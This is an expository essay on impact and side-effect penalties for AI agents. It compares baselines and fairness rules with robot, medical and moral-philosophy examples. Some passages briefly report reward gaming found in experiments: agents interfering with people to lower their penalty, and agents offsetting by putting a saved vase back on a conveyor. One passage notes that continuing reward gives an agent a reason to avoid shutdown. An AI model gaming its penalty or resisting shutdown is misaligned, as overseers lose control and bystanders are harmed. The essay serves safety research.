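Cookson and colleagues think symmetry is the more important condition, so they give up contraction. Their proposed rule, Flipped-MNW (for "maximum Nash welfare"), subtracts each person's loss from the highest loss they face under any available option, then chooses the lottery that maximises the product of the results. The rule guarantees individual fair share.

In the kitchen without option D, Ana's ceiling is 6, from C, and Ben's is 1.

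| Option | Losses (Ana, Ben) | Ana: 6 − loss | Ben: 1 − loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses A for certain. A coin toss between A and B scores only 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, and no other lottery beats A either. If we put D back, D scores 6 × 1 = 6 and wins, so under this rule the robot at least leaves people alone when it can.

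If C isn't available, Ana's ceiling drops to 3, A scores zero, and the best choice is a coin toss between A and B. So when C is available, the robot harms Ana every time rather than half the time, because C would have harmed her even more. Giving up contraction allows this, which is a serious weakness in an agent that generates its own options, since adding a terrible one can change what it does to people.

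Flipped-MNW also works poorly as a penalty. It gives B, C and E the same score, although Ben loses 1 point under B and Ana loses 6 under C. This matters less in a rule for choosing lotteries, which can mix B with something better for Ben. But a penalty must score each action separately so that the agent can weigh it against the task reward.

Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also give unintuitive results when the public decision amounts to a division of chores. They leave open whether any rule could do well both in such cases and in general.

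If we don't clip losses, the flip also removes the baseline. Ana's highest loss is her baseline minus her lowest available level, so subtracting her actual loss from it leaves her actual level minus that lowest level. Flipped-MNW is then the Nash product of levels, with each person's level measured from the lowest one the robot could leave them at.

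## Which baseline should losses be measured from?

For most bystanders, a designer should measure losses from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since it started work. A baseline that resets after every action lets the agent repeatedly take small amounts from the same person. But when somebody depends on the agent to act, inaction is a poor baseline, and the designer has to choose another.

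### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for side-effect penalties:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent started.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it started.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped its latest action but done everything before that as usual.

If the robot acts once, with an immediate effect, and nothing else changes, all three baselines give the same loss. They differ when other people, nature or the robot's own earlier actions also affect someone's welfare. Suppose Ana's welfare is 10 when the robot starts. The table shows her total clipped loss in four cases.

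| What happens | Ana's final level | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A housemate eats Ana's lunch (−2), then the robot uses up her milk (−1) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana's parcel arrives (+3), then the robot damages it (−2) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The robot leaves the oven on, and an hour later Ana's bread burns (−4) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
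| The robot leaves the oven on, but turns it off in time | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the lunch that the housemate ate. The robot could reduce its penalty by hiding the lunch, and agents in experiments have interfered with other people in much this way. The baseline doesn't penalize the robot for damaging the parcel, because Ana still ends up better off than she started.

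The inaction baseline gives a sensible answer in all four cases, but the robot has to predict what would have happened if it had never acted, and this gets harder the longer it works. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) notes that lifting a finger could eventually change which children are born, through its effects on the weather. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) says that in an environment this sensitive, a strict penalty may stop the agent from doing anything. A penalty on bystanders' losses is less likely to do this if it averages over possible outcomes before clipping, because unpredictable effects help people about as often as they hurt them.

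With the stepwise baseline, the robot only has to imagine skipping one action. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline partly because an agent that receives a penalty at every step could otherwise pay many times for a single action. (Charging the penalty once, at the end of the task, also avoids this.)

But the stepwise baseline misses the burnt bread. By the time it burns, the oven is already on, so the bread would burn even if the robot did nothing next. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the robot predicts what will happen if it does nothing from now on and what would have happened if it had also skipped its latest action. This comparison detects the 4-point loss as soon as the robot leaves the oven on.

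### Undoing earlier harm

With rollouts, the robot has a loss of 4 even if it turns the oven off in time. Leaving the oven on adds the whole predicted loss, and turning it off later subtracts nothing, because clipping counts the improvement as zero.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more dangerous case. A self-driving car accelerates toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the car receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later stops, so it has no reason to brake. With the inaction baseline, it can avoid the penalty by stopping.

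Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes its own earlier effects, which is sometimes undesirable. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if they had done nothing.

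Clipped losses to bystanders largely avoid this problem. Saving the vase leaves its owner better off than if the agent had done nothing, so the clipped loss is already zero and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. This is consistent with the experiments, in which penalties that counted changes in both directions led to offsetting, but a clipped penalty that counted only irreversible losses did not.

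The problem remains when the task leaves somebody worse off. Suppose the robot's job is to move Ben's bicycle out of a fire exit, which gives Ben a longer walk. After collecting its reward, the robot could reduce its penalty by putting the bicycle back. Vika suggests continuing to give the reward for as long as the exit is clear. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other side effects, many tasks have no clear finishing point, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

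### Five tasks in a row

The choice of baseline matters most for max-loss when the robot does many small tasks. Suppose Ana starts at 10 and Ben at 6. The robot has five tasks, and each takes either 1 point from Ben or 1.5 from Ana.

| Rule | Tasks charged to Ben | Tasks charged to Ana | Total losses (Ana, Ben) | Final levels (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-loss, baseline reset at each task | 5 | 0 | 0, 5 | 10, 1 |
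| Max-loss, fixed baseline | 3 | 2 | 3, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Leximin on final levels | 2 | 3 | 4.5, 2 | 5.5, 4 |

If the baseline resets after each task, the robot faces the same choice every time, and a loss of 1 is always smaller than a loss of 1.5. By the fifth task, the baseline already includes Ben's first four losses.

With a fixed baseline, the robot looks at each person's total loss. If Ben bears the loss from k of the five tasks, he loses k and Ana loses 1.5(5 − k). The larger loss is smallest when k is 3, and both people then lose 3.

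Under leximin, the robot compares final levels, which are 6 − k for Ben and 2.5 + 1.5k for Ana if Ben pays k times. The lowest level is 4 whether Ben pays once or twice. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of paying twice, because the better-off person then ends up at 5.5 instead of 5.

In this example, the fixed baseline matters more than planning. A robot that chose one task at a time, but always looked at total losses since the start, would also impose a loss on Ben three times and on Ana twice. Planning would help if, say, the losses from the last two tasks could only fall on Ben. The robot should then impose two of the first three losses on Ana. Without planning, it would impose only one of them on her, and Ben would lose 4 overall instead of 3.

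Planning ahead doesn't stop losses from concentrating on one person if the baseline resets for each task. Suppose the robot adds up the largest loss from each task. The penalty is 5 if Ben bears the loss all five times, but 6 if he bears it three times and Ana twice, even though nobody then loses more than 3 in total.

The sum rule doesn't have this problem. As long as nobody gains, the losses from separate tasks add up to the overall loss, so the robot makes the same choices with either baseline. It imposes the loss on Ben all five times, because that gives the smallest total. Existing penalties on losses are sums, so their designers had no reason to worry about this. A designer who replaces the sum with max-loss may also have to replace the baseline.

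Vika suggests another way to limit offsetting, which is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. If each of the five tasks earns a reward, Ben again bears the losses from all of them. The same happens if the robot starts every task in a new session with no record of the earlier ones.

A baseline that never resets also has a drawback. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing changes from long ago may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them. They think a limited window may be a reasonable compromise. A designer using max-loss could also let the baseline move forward, keep a running total of each person's losses, and apply the rule to the totals.

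### Choosing a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the designer choose what to compare an action with. They start from a common view in philosophy, on which an action harms somebody if that person would have been better off without it. They then replace "without it" with a specific default action. The expected harm of an action a is

harm(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

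where U(a) is the person's welfare after action a, and U(ā) is what the same person's welfare would have been after the default action ā. This is an expected clipped loss, with the default action providing the baseline and the clipping done before the averaging.

The default can be an action rather than doing nothing. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is just an acquaintance, the natural default is that she keeps them, so she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him by the full value of having them.

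### Why losses are harder to know than levels

Calculating a person's level requires one outcome, while calculating their loss requires two, only one of which actually happens. After the robot has finished in the kitchen, it can observe how the next cook gets on, but not how the same cook would have got on if the robot had never entered.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

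Suppose we know only that 20 of every 100 patients die with a treatment and that 50 would die without it. The 20 who die might all have died anyway, or they might all have survived without the treatment. The treatment could therefore have killed anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients.

A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows how many people survive with and without treatment, but not how each person would have fared under the other condition.

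To get a single figure, we need a causal model of which patients respond to which treatment. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. The table shows the resulting groups. If given Treatment 2, everyone with the allergy dies and everyone else survives.

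| Untreated | Given Treatment 1 | Share without the allergy | Share with the allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 40% | 10% |
| Dies | Survives | 24% | 6% |
| Dies | Dies | 16% | 4% |

If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the 10% who have the allergy but would have recovered untreated.

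Clipping makes these figures hard to find. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average welfare between the action and the default. A trial can measure that difference, which is 30 lives per 100 patients for both treatments, but it can't show whether a treatment saves 30 people and kills none or saves 40 and kills 10. A designer who sums unclipped losses needs only the difference.

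Another way to avoid the problem is to average each patient's prospects first and clip afterwards. If the doctor knows nothing else about a patient, either treatment raises their chance of survival from 50% to 80%, so the clipped loss is zero. But then the deaths Treatment 2 causes no longer count towards the penalty.

If the agent doesn't know the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the highest harm consistent with the data. This is safe, but the highest harm is 20% for both treatments, so the penalty can't distinguish between them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) warns that such worst-case methods can be too conservative and may yield no recommendation.

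Knowing more about each patient is more useful. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows how to tighten the limits with information collected before treatment. Suppose a blood test identified the patients who would recover untreated. Treatment 2 lowers survival in that group from 100% to 80%, so it must kill exactly 20% of them. Everyone in the other group would die untreated, so the treatment can't cause any additional deaths there. The overall figure is therefore exactly 10%, and the same reasoning gives zero for Treatment 1.

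Some critics would avoid these comparisons. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a counter-argument to this approach, sets out interventionist harm, which doesn't depend on which outcomes are paired in the same person. The side-effect experiments in small simulated worlds didn't face this problem, because a researcher can rerun a simulation with the same random events and see both outcomes, which an agent among real people can't do. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies counterfactual harm to sequences of actions, notes that an action with better results on average can still harm many people if its effects vary enough from person to person.

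### Default utilities, and how 0 and 10% become 16% and 20%

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) analyse the same two treatments and find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They agree with Richens and colleagues about who lives and who dies, but differ from them in three ways.

They compare each treatment with every alternative, not only with no treatment. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, the 16% without the allergy would have survived if the doctor had chosen Treatment 2, so they count as harmed. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did.

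Beckers and colleagues also use a broader idea of causation. After Treatment 2, 20% of patients die. With Treatment 1, 16% would have survived and 4% would have died anyway. But the drug killed that 4% before the disease could, so Beckers and colleagues count their deaths as caused by the treatment too. For the same reason, a thief who steals Bob's golf clubs just before another thief would have taken them is usually thought to have harmed him. After Treatment 1, the equivalent 4% die of the disease, so they don't count. Without this broader idea, the figure for both treatments would be 16%.

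Finally, they use a default utility, a level of welfare that a person can reasonably expect. An outcome at or above this level can't be a harm. For the treatments, they set it at the welfare of a cured patient. If u is the person's actual welfare, u′ is their welfare under an alternative and d is their default utility, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

using whichever alternative makes this largest. In one of their examples, a diner has a $100 bill and the customary tip is 20%. If the diner has only $5 and leaves it all, the waiter isn't harmed, because no alternative would have been better. If the diner has $30 and leaves $20, the waiter isn't harmed either, because $20 is all that a waiter can expect.

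A default action makes the baseline depend on what would have happened to a particular person. A default utility can bring levels back into the calculation. Take Ana and Ben's original kitchen, with baselines of 10 and 3, and leave out option C. If each person's default utility is their own baseline, harm equals clipped loss, so a robot that minimises the largest harm chooses B over A. If the default utility is 5 for both of them, Ana's fall from 10 to 7 under option A doesn't count, while Ben's fall from 3 to 2 counts as 1. The robot then chooses A, as it would under maximin.

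If we put option C back, even doing nothing counts as harming Ben by 1, because the robot could have raised him to 4 by taking 6 points from Ana. Richens and colleagues object to results like this. In their example, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and a thief robs him. The thief would have left Bob alone if he had been holding a club. If we compare Alice's choice with every alternative, she counts as having harmed Bob, even though she only failed to help him.

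In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) accept that people will disagree about default utilities, and they treat this as an advantage. Suppose an automated system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital points out that the system is more accurate overall. Their definition of harm makes clear that the family and the hospital disagree about the default, although it can't settle the disagreement.

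### Does a default of doing nothing excuse neglect?

Beckers and colleagues argue that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor who wanted only to minimise harm would then prefer treating nobody to using Treatment 2, even though 30 more of every 100 patients would die.

Richens and colleagues reply that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that choosing an action as the default doesn't mean approving of it. If medical guidelines require Treatment 1, the right default for judging a doctor is Treatment 1. In their causal model, withholding it then harms 30% of patients, the 24% and the 6% whom it would have saved. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the default is still to do nothing, so walking past does no harm. They also subtract harm from expected welfare rather than minimising harm alone, so the lives a treatment saves still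 count in its favour.

This is a good answer for medicine, where written guidelines often say what the default should be, but it is less helpful for a general side-effect penalty. Vika explains in a reply to a reader that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, because specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment. If the agent is never deployed and somebody dies in the meantime, that death is not part of the agent's impact.

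That seems right for a cleaning robot but not for one that looks after people. Suppose a robot has taken over from the nurse who used to give Ben his medicine, and Ben is at 6 if he gets it and at 1 if he doesn't. If the baseline is what would happen with an idle robot, Ben's baseline is 1. His clipped loss is then zero whether the robot gives him half a dose, which leaves him at 4, or gives him none. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the same problem with a car on a winding road. The car would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee on its passenger.

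One solution is to measure losses from what would have happened if nobody had deployed the robot, rather than if it had stood idle. Without the robot, the nurse would still be there and Ben would be at 6, so half a dose counts as a loss of 2 and no dose as a loss of 5. This baseline requires a guess about staffing but no judgement about duties.

The baseline could also be an agent that hands every decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes such a proposal by Kosoy, who meant it as a standard for an agent's performance. A designer could instead write a simple, safe baseline policy, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and isn't always possible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

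### Does a baseline entrench an unfair start?

A baseline can also protect advantages that somebody should never have had. Suppose 2 of Ana's 10 points come from a kitchen shelf she took from Ben last week. If the robot gives the shelf back, a clipped-loss penalty counts Ana's loss of 2 but not Ben's gain, so the robot has a reason to leave the shelf with Ana. Lindner and colleagues note that impact penalties rest on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit them, but this arrangement suits only Ana.

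The inaction baseline is meant to separate the agent's effects from everything else, and using it doesn't require believing that the starting point is fair. A robot that corrected injustices on its own initiative would have to know who was entitled to what, and its mistakes would harm people's welfare. Someone with the authority to decide can instead give the robot the task of returning the shelf, with a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for Ana's loss.

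The designer could also build a fairer starting point into the default. If Ana's default utility is set at 8, losing the shelf doesn't count as a harm, because she still has everything she could reasonably expect. But somebody has to work out that figure first, and most real disputes are about what it should be.

These replies are weaker when the robot must take something from someone. In the five-task case, under max-loss with a fixed baseline, the robot takes 3 points from each person, which is half of Ben's welfare and less than a third of Ana's. If the designer then resets the baseline for next week's tasks, Ana's will be 7 and Ben's 3.

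## Does a large loss or a low level give the stronger complaint?

In a well-known model from moral philosophy, a person's complaint grows both with how badly off they end up and with how much better off they could have been. The model measures the loss from the best outcome that was open to the person, not from what would have happened if nobody had acted. Some objections to counting losses depend on this choice of baseline, and others apply to any baseline.

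### Scanlon's test and the Complaint Model

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He assumes that everybody wants principles that others could accept too. A person therefore can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens them, since the alternatives may burden somebody else more.

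In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon compares two principles. One gives the highest average welfare but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off. Under the other, nobody is nearly so badly off. Scanlon says the Losers' complaint depends on how bad their position is in absolute terms and how much better it would be under the second principle, as well as on their being the worst-off. We then have to weigh their complaint against what other people would give up.

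The Complaint Model turns these remarks into a rule. As Voorhoeve defines it in *Should Losses Count?*, a person can reasonably reject an outcome if their complaint against it is larger than anyone else's complaint against any alternative. The size of a complaint depends on the person's level and on their loss relative to the best outcome available to them. In effect, this is the max-loss rule with complaints in place of losses.

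Scanlon doesn't fully endorse the model. Alm (2008) explains in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation* that Scanlon allows objections that aren't about welfare, such as objections about a person's status. Scanlon also thinks we often take existing entitlements for granted. When we ask how much people must give to those in need, for example, we assume the givers own what they have.

Voorhoeve shows the model's appeal with a council that can either improve a park or knock down a wall. One resident, whose ocean view is blocked by the wall, would be at level 49 if the council improves the park and 79 if it knocks down the wall. Another, who walks a dog in the park, would be at 52 if the council improves the park and 48 if it knocks down the wall. Under leximin, the council should improve the park, because the lowest level is then 49 instead of 48. One comfortable person would then miss out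 on 30 points so that another comfortable person could have 4 more.

The sum rule would pick the wall, but contractualists are wary of adding up benefits to different people. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. To save him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. With enough viewers, their combined annoyance outweighs Jones's pain, but if we compare complaints one at a time, his is the strongest.

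Voorhoeve measures a person's complaint as the square root of their best available welfare minus the square root of their actual welfare, so a point of welfare matters more at a low level. The resident with the view has a complaint of 1.9 against the park, and the dog walker has one of 0.3 against removing the wall, so the council should remove the wall. If the dog walker's levels were 4 and 0 instead of 52 and 48, their complaint would be 2, and the council should improve the park.

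### The best Ben could have had

In Ana and Ben's kitchen, Ana's best available level is 10 and Ben's is 4, which he reaches only under option C. The table shows each person's loss from their best available level. The last column uses Voorhoeve's square roots.

| Option | Ana's loss from 10 | Ben's loss from 4 | Largest loss | Largest complaint with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
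| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.52 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.16 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |

Doing nothing still ranks first, but it now gives Ben a complaint of 1 for the "loss" of a benefit he never had, much as it counted as harming him under Beckers and colleagues' definition.

Suppose the robot has to act. With square roots, it picks A over B when option C is available. Without C, Ben's best level falls to 3 and his complaint against B falls to 0.32, so the robot picks B. C's availability therefore determines whether the robot harms Ana or Ben, even though it wouldn't choose C. If we measure complaints from inaction instead, Ben's complaint against B is 0.32 whether or not C is available.

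The two comparisons also differ on swapping Ana's and Ben's levels, which a clipped-loss penalty discourages. Ben has a complaint of 7 if the robot leaves the levels alone, and Ana has a complaint of 7 if it swaps them, so the Complaint Model ranks the two options equally. It therefore doesn't support counting losses on the grounds that people shouldn't have things taken from them.

Because a person's best level depends on the available options, the model can also rank outcomes in a cycle. Bertil Tungodden made this objection, and Voorhoeve illustrates it with three outcomes, P, Q and R. The figures already include the extra weight given to points at low levels.

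| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| R | 4.5 | 7 | 7 |

In a choice between P and Q, the largest complaint is 2.5 against P and 2 against Q, so Q wins. Between Q and R, the largest complaint is 2 against Q and 1.5 against R, so R wins. But between P and R, the largest complaint is 3 against P and 3.5 against R, so P wins.

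Voorhoeve replies that P compared with Q is not the same alternative as P compared with R, because the losses differ. Anyone who insists they are the same has already assumed that losses don't matter. This fairly answers the charge of inconsistency, but he accepts that the model is inconvenient to use, since we can't eliminate options by comparing them in pairs. If all three outcomes are available and we measure each person's loss from their best outcome, Q wins, but if P is then removed, R wins.

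A fixed inaction baseline avoids the problem. Each outcome has one score, whatever else is available, so there can be no cycle.

### A queue in which every place gets worse

Voorhoeve's main objection to the Complaint Model is to the choices it leads to. In his example, 900 people live evenly spaced around the coast of a circular island. All have a disease that gets steadily worse and kills after 1,000 days. A treatment stops the decline but doesn't reverse it, and each day of delay counts morally as an equal harm. The treatment is at the centre of the island, and the coastal road runs one way, with a day's drive between neighbours.

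We can reach the coast by one road, Alpha, which leads to patient 1, or by another, Omega, which leads to patient 900 but takes a day longer. In a second version, a faster road, Psi, also leads to patient 900. The table shows how many days each patient waits.

| Patient | Alpha | Omega | Psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 899 | 899 | 901 | 900 |
| 900 | 900 | 2 | 1 |

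In a choice between Alpha and Omega, the Complaint Model picks Omega, because patient 900 loses 898 days under Alpha and nobody loses more than 2 under Omega. But every place in the queue has a wait one day longer under Omega. The first person treated waits 2 days instead of 1, and the last waits 901 instead of 900, which leaves that person worse off than patient 900 would have been under Alpha. Voorhoeve thinks Omega is clearly the wrong choice.

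He considers two repairs. The first, suggested by David Brink, lets many smaller complaints outweigh a larger one if they are close enough to it in size. This doesn't help, because patient 900's complaint is 449 times as large as anybody else's. The second adds up all the complaints. This favours Alpha, since the complaints against it total 898 and those against the other option total 1,798. But it makes the losses redundant, because a sum of unclipped losses ranks options the same way as a sum of levels.

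This second argument depends on measuring losses from each person's best possible outcome. Nobody can do better than that, so there are never any gains to clip, but there can be gains if the baseline is inaction.

Voorhoeve then asks whether large losses should at least break ties. The places in the queue are exactly as good under Psi as under Alpha, but patient 900 waits 899 days less and each of the other 899 people waits one day more. The people he asked disagreed about whether to prefer Psi, and he was unsure himself.

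Voorhoeve changes the case so that patient 1's disease advances twice as fast after the first day. Going to patient 900 first then leaves patient 1 as ill as anyone else would be after 3 days. The second-best place is now worse than under Alpha, and no place is better. He thinks Alpha must be right here, and appeals to Anonymous Pareto, which ranks one outcome above another if it is better for at least one place and worse for none, regardless of who occupies each place. Anyone who still wants large losses to break ties has to explain why even a tiny improvement in one place should always take priority over them.

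Frances Kamm offers a counterexample to Anonymous Pareto. Two people are drowning and we can save only one. If we save the second, we can also pick up a third swimmer, who would otherwise reach shore with a bad cold. Under Anonymous Pareto, we should save the second person and prevent the cold. Kamm thinks we should toss a coin, because a cold shouldn't determine who lives. Voorhoeve replies that if an equal chance of rescue is worth something, it is a benefit to both people, and we should include it when we compare the outcomes. If it is worth nothing, he says, we should save the second person. This reply answers the example, but it has to count a chance of survival as part of a person's level even if that person then drowns.

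If we measure losses relative to inaction, the original island case does not support Omega. Everybody dies without treatment, so nobody suffers a loss whichever road is taken. The max-loss rule therefore ranks Alpha and Omega equally, which is unhelpful but not perverse.

We can bring the problem back by changing the baseline. Suppose a driver is about to deliver the treatment by Psi, and our own work has to close that road. We can divert the driver to Alpha or Omega. Compared with Psi, Alpha costs patient 900 a delay of 899 days and saves everyone else a day. Omega costs everybody one day. The max-loss rule picks Omega, although every place in the queue is worse than under Alpha. (The sum of clipped losses narrowly favours Alpha, by 899 to 900.)

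So a fixed baseline can still conflict with Anonymous Pareto, but Voorhoeve's argument for the principle no longer applies in the same way. He assumes that no option is the status quo, and he argues that nobody has a claim to a particular place because the queue hasn't formed. Here it has formed, and patient 900 was about to be treated first. Whether sparing that patient justifies a day's delay for everybody is much harder to decide than the original question.

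### Otsuka's twins and the new airport

Anonymous Pareto ignores which person ends up at which level. Otsuka (2017) argues in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off* that this is a mistake.

In the main example, you are going to adopt twins who will be born next year. One of them will be Beth whatever you do. You can prevent a syndrome that would kill her at 50, so that she lives to 70 instead. But your choice also affects which other child is conceived. If you help Beth, her twin will be Cathy, who will die at 50. If you don't, her twin will be Ann, who will live to 71.

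The two lifespans are 70 and 50 if you help Beth, and 71 and 50 if you don't. Under Anonymous Pareto, you should therefore not help her. Otsuka thinks you should, because Beth would otherwise lose twenty years and nobody has a competing complaint. Cathy's life is worth living and couldn't have been longer, and if Ann never exists, she has no complaint.

This doesn't refute Voorhoeve, who considers only choices that affect the same, already existing people. On the island, moving patient 900 forward pushes other patients back, and they can complain. The twins case shows that one person's large loss can matter more than a slightly better set of levels, but not that it matters more than other people's losses. That narrower conclusion requires only that we keep track of who has lost what, as an inaction baseline does, and not that we measure from the best alternative.

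Otsuka doesn't choose between options by complaints alone. Suppose a third option would give Cathy 69 years and a fourth child, Dana, 50. Nobody would have a complaint against it, because Cathy could not have lived longer and Dana could not otherwise have existed. Otsuka would still choose the first option, with lifespans of 71 and 50. He concludes that a complaint has full strength when the person already exists, but counts for much less when the person's existence depends on the choice.

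His explanation of this difference relies more on the alternatives. A government has to build an airport either southwest or southeast of a city. Villagers near the chosen site will suffer severely. Those near the other site, and those due south, will suffer moderately. If the government picks the southwest, the southeasterners and the southerners suffer equally and end up equally well off. Otsuka thinks the southeasterners have the weaker complaint, because the other site would have been much worse for them.

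An inaction baseline gives both groups the same complaint, since the airport has made them worse off by the same amount. That seems at least as reasonable as Otsuka's view, because the southeasterners may feel relieved but have as much noise to live with as the southerners. Otsuka's view also allows people to weaken a complaint by adding a worse option. In the kitchen example, Ana's complaint against falling to 7 under option A would be weaker if option C, which leaves her at 4, were a serious possibility. Otsuka limits this by excluding manifestly unreasonable options, but we then need a separate moral judgement about which options those are.

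Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, applies the same idea to Rawls, who measures gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. That is a third possible baseline, and it may differ from both inaction and anyone's best alternative.

### Parfit's objection about starting points

Derek Parfit argues in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that contractualists give too much weight to the size of a loss and too little to how well off people are to begin with. He compares two cases in which doctors must choose whom to treat. Jack and the other patients are all 25, and the figures show the age each will live to.

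| Case | Choice | Jack | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Treat nobody | 30 | 70 |
| One | Treat Jack | 70 | 70 |
| One | Treat the others | 30 | 75 |
| Two | Treat nobody | 30 | 30 |
| Two | Treat Jack alone | 70 | 30 |
| Two | Treat everybody | 35 | 35 |

In Case One, comparing individual losses favours treating Jack, who would lose 40 years without treatment, while each of the others would lose 5. Parfit finds this conclusion plausible unless the others are very numerous, but he thinks Jack should come first for a different reason, which is that Jack would otherwise die at 30, while the others will reach 70 anyway.

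Case Two removes that reason by giving everybody the same starting point. Jack loses 35 years if the doctors treat everybody, and each of the others loses 5 if they treat Jack alone. Comparing one loss with another still favours Jack, even against a million people. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong, and that treating everybody would be better even if there were only six or seven others. The Complaint Model still favours Jack if it uses Voorhoeve's square roots, because Jack's complaint is about 2.5 and everybody else's is about 0.4.

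Parfit concludes that contractualists should let people appeal to the total benefit to a group and should give more weight to how badly off people are. He accepts that cases like the second, with equal starting points and very unequal possible benefits, are uncommon. Their purpose is to separate the size of a loss from the level of the person who bears it.

In Parfit's cases, neither treatment makes anybody worse off than doing nothing, so the cases need adapting before they apply to losses measured against inaction. Suppose that, left alone, Jack will live to 70 and a million others to 35. We have to either cut Jack's life to 35 or cut each of theirs to 30. The final lifespans are the same as in Case Two, and the max-loss rule again protects Jack, this time by taking five years from each of a million people who already have far less. Jack has a better complaint than before, because we would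 be taking years he was going to have, but surely it can't justify taking five million years from the others. Parfit's objection therefore applies almost as strongly when the baseline is fixed at inaction.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) is inclined to agree with Parfit that the strength of a person's reason for wanting a benefit can depend on how badly off they would be without it. He also thinks it was a mistake to compare only the strongest reason on each side.

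On his revised view, only an individual can reject a principle, and only for personal reasons. But that individual has to consider everybody else's reasons, and these can add up. Suppose one stranger is on a rock as the tide rises and two are on another. The single stranger's reason to want rescue is balanced by the same reason from one of the two. The other person's reason is left over, so it would be unreasonable for the single stranger to reject a principle of saving the two.

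The same approach could stop Jack from rejecting treatment for everybody, but only if we know how many losses of 5 years balance one of 35. Scanlon says he has no general answer. He also thinks some reasons are too trivial or otherwise irrelevant to count, so a football audience's reasons still can't outweigh Jones's. This makes his view more plausible but less precise. A rule that compares only the largest complaints is easier to apply, but Scanlon no longer thinks it is right.

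Scanlon keeps his view in response to another of Parfit's cases. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If we measure each person's loss from their best alternative, White has the larger complaint, so Grey has to give up the organ. But most people think Grey may keep it.

Scanlon replies that we have to consider life under a general rule. If organs went to whoever would gain the most from them, nobody could count on keeping theirs, and White might soon have to give the new organ to someone else. People therefore have reason to want secure possession of what they have, as well as help when they need it.

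The case of Grey and White is the best support in the debate for measuring losses from inaction. Comparing each person with their best alternative treats taking an organ from Grey and withholding one from White as the same kind of loss. An inaction baseline counts only the first as a loss, because White would not have had the organ anyway.

But Scanlon doesn't think that security always takes priority. If a passer-by could save a drowning child with little sacrifice, he thinks the child's claim to rescue is clearly strong enough to prevail. If the passer-by walks on, the child loses nothing relative to a baseline of inaction.

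## Can one rule use both losses and levels?

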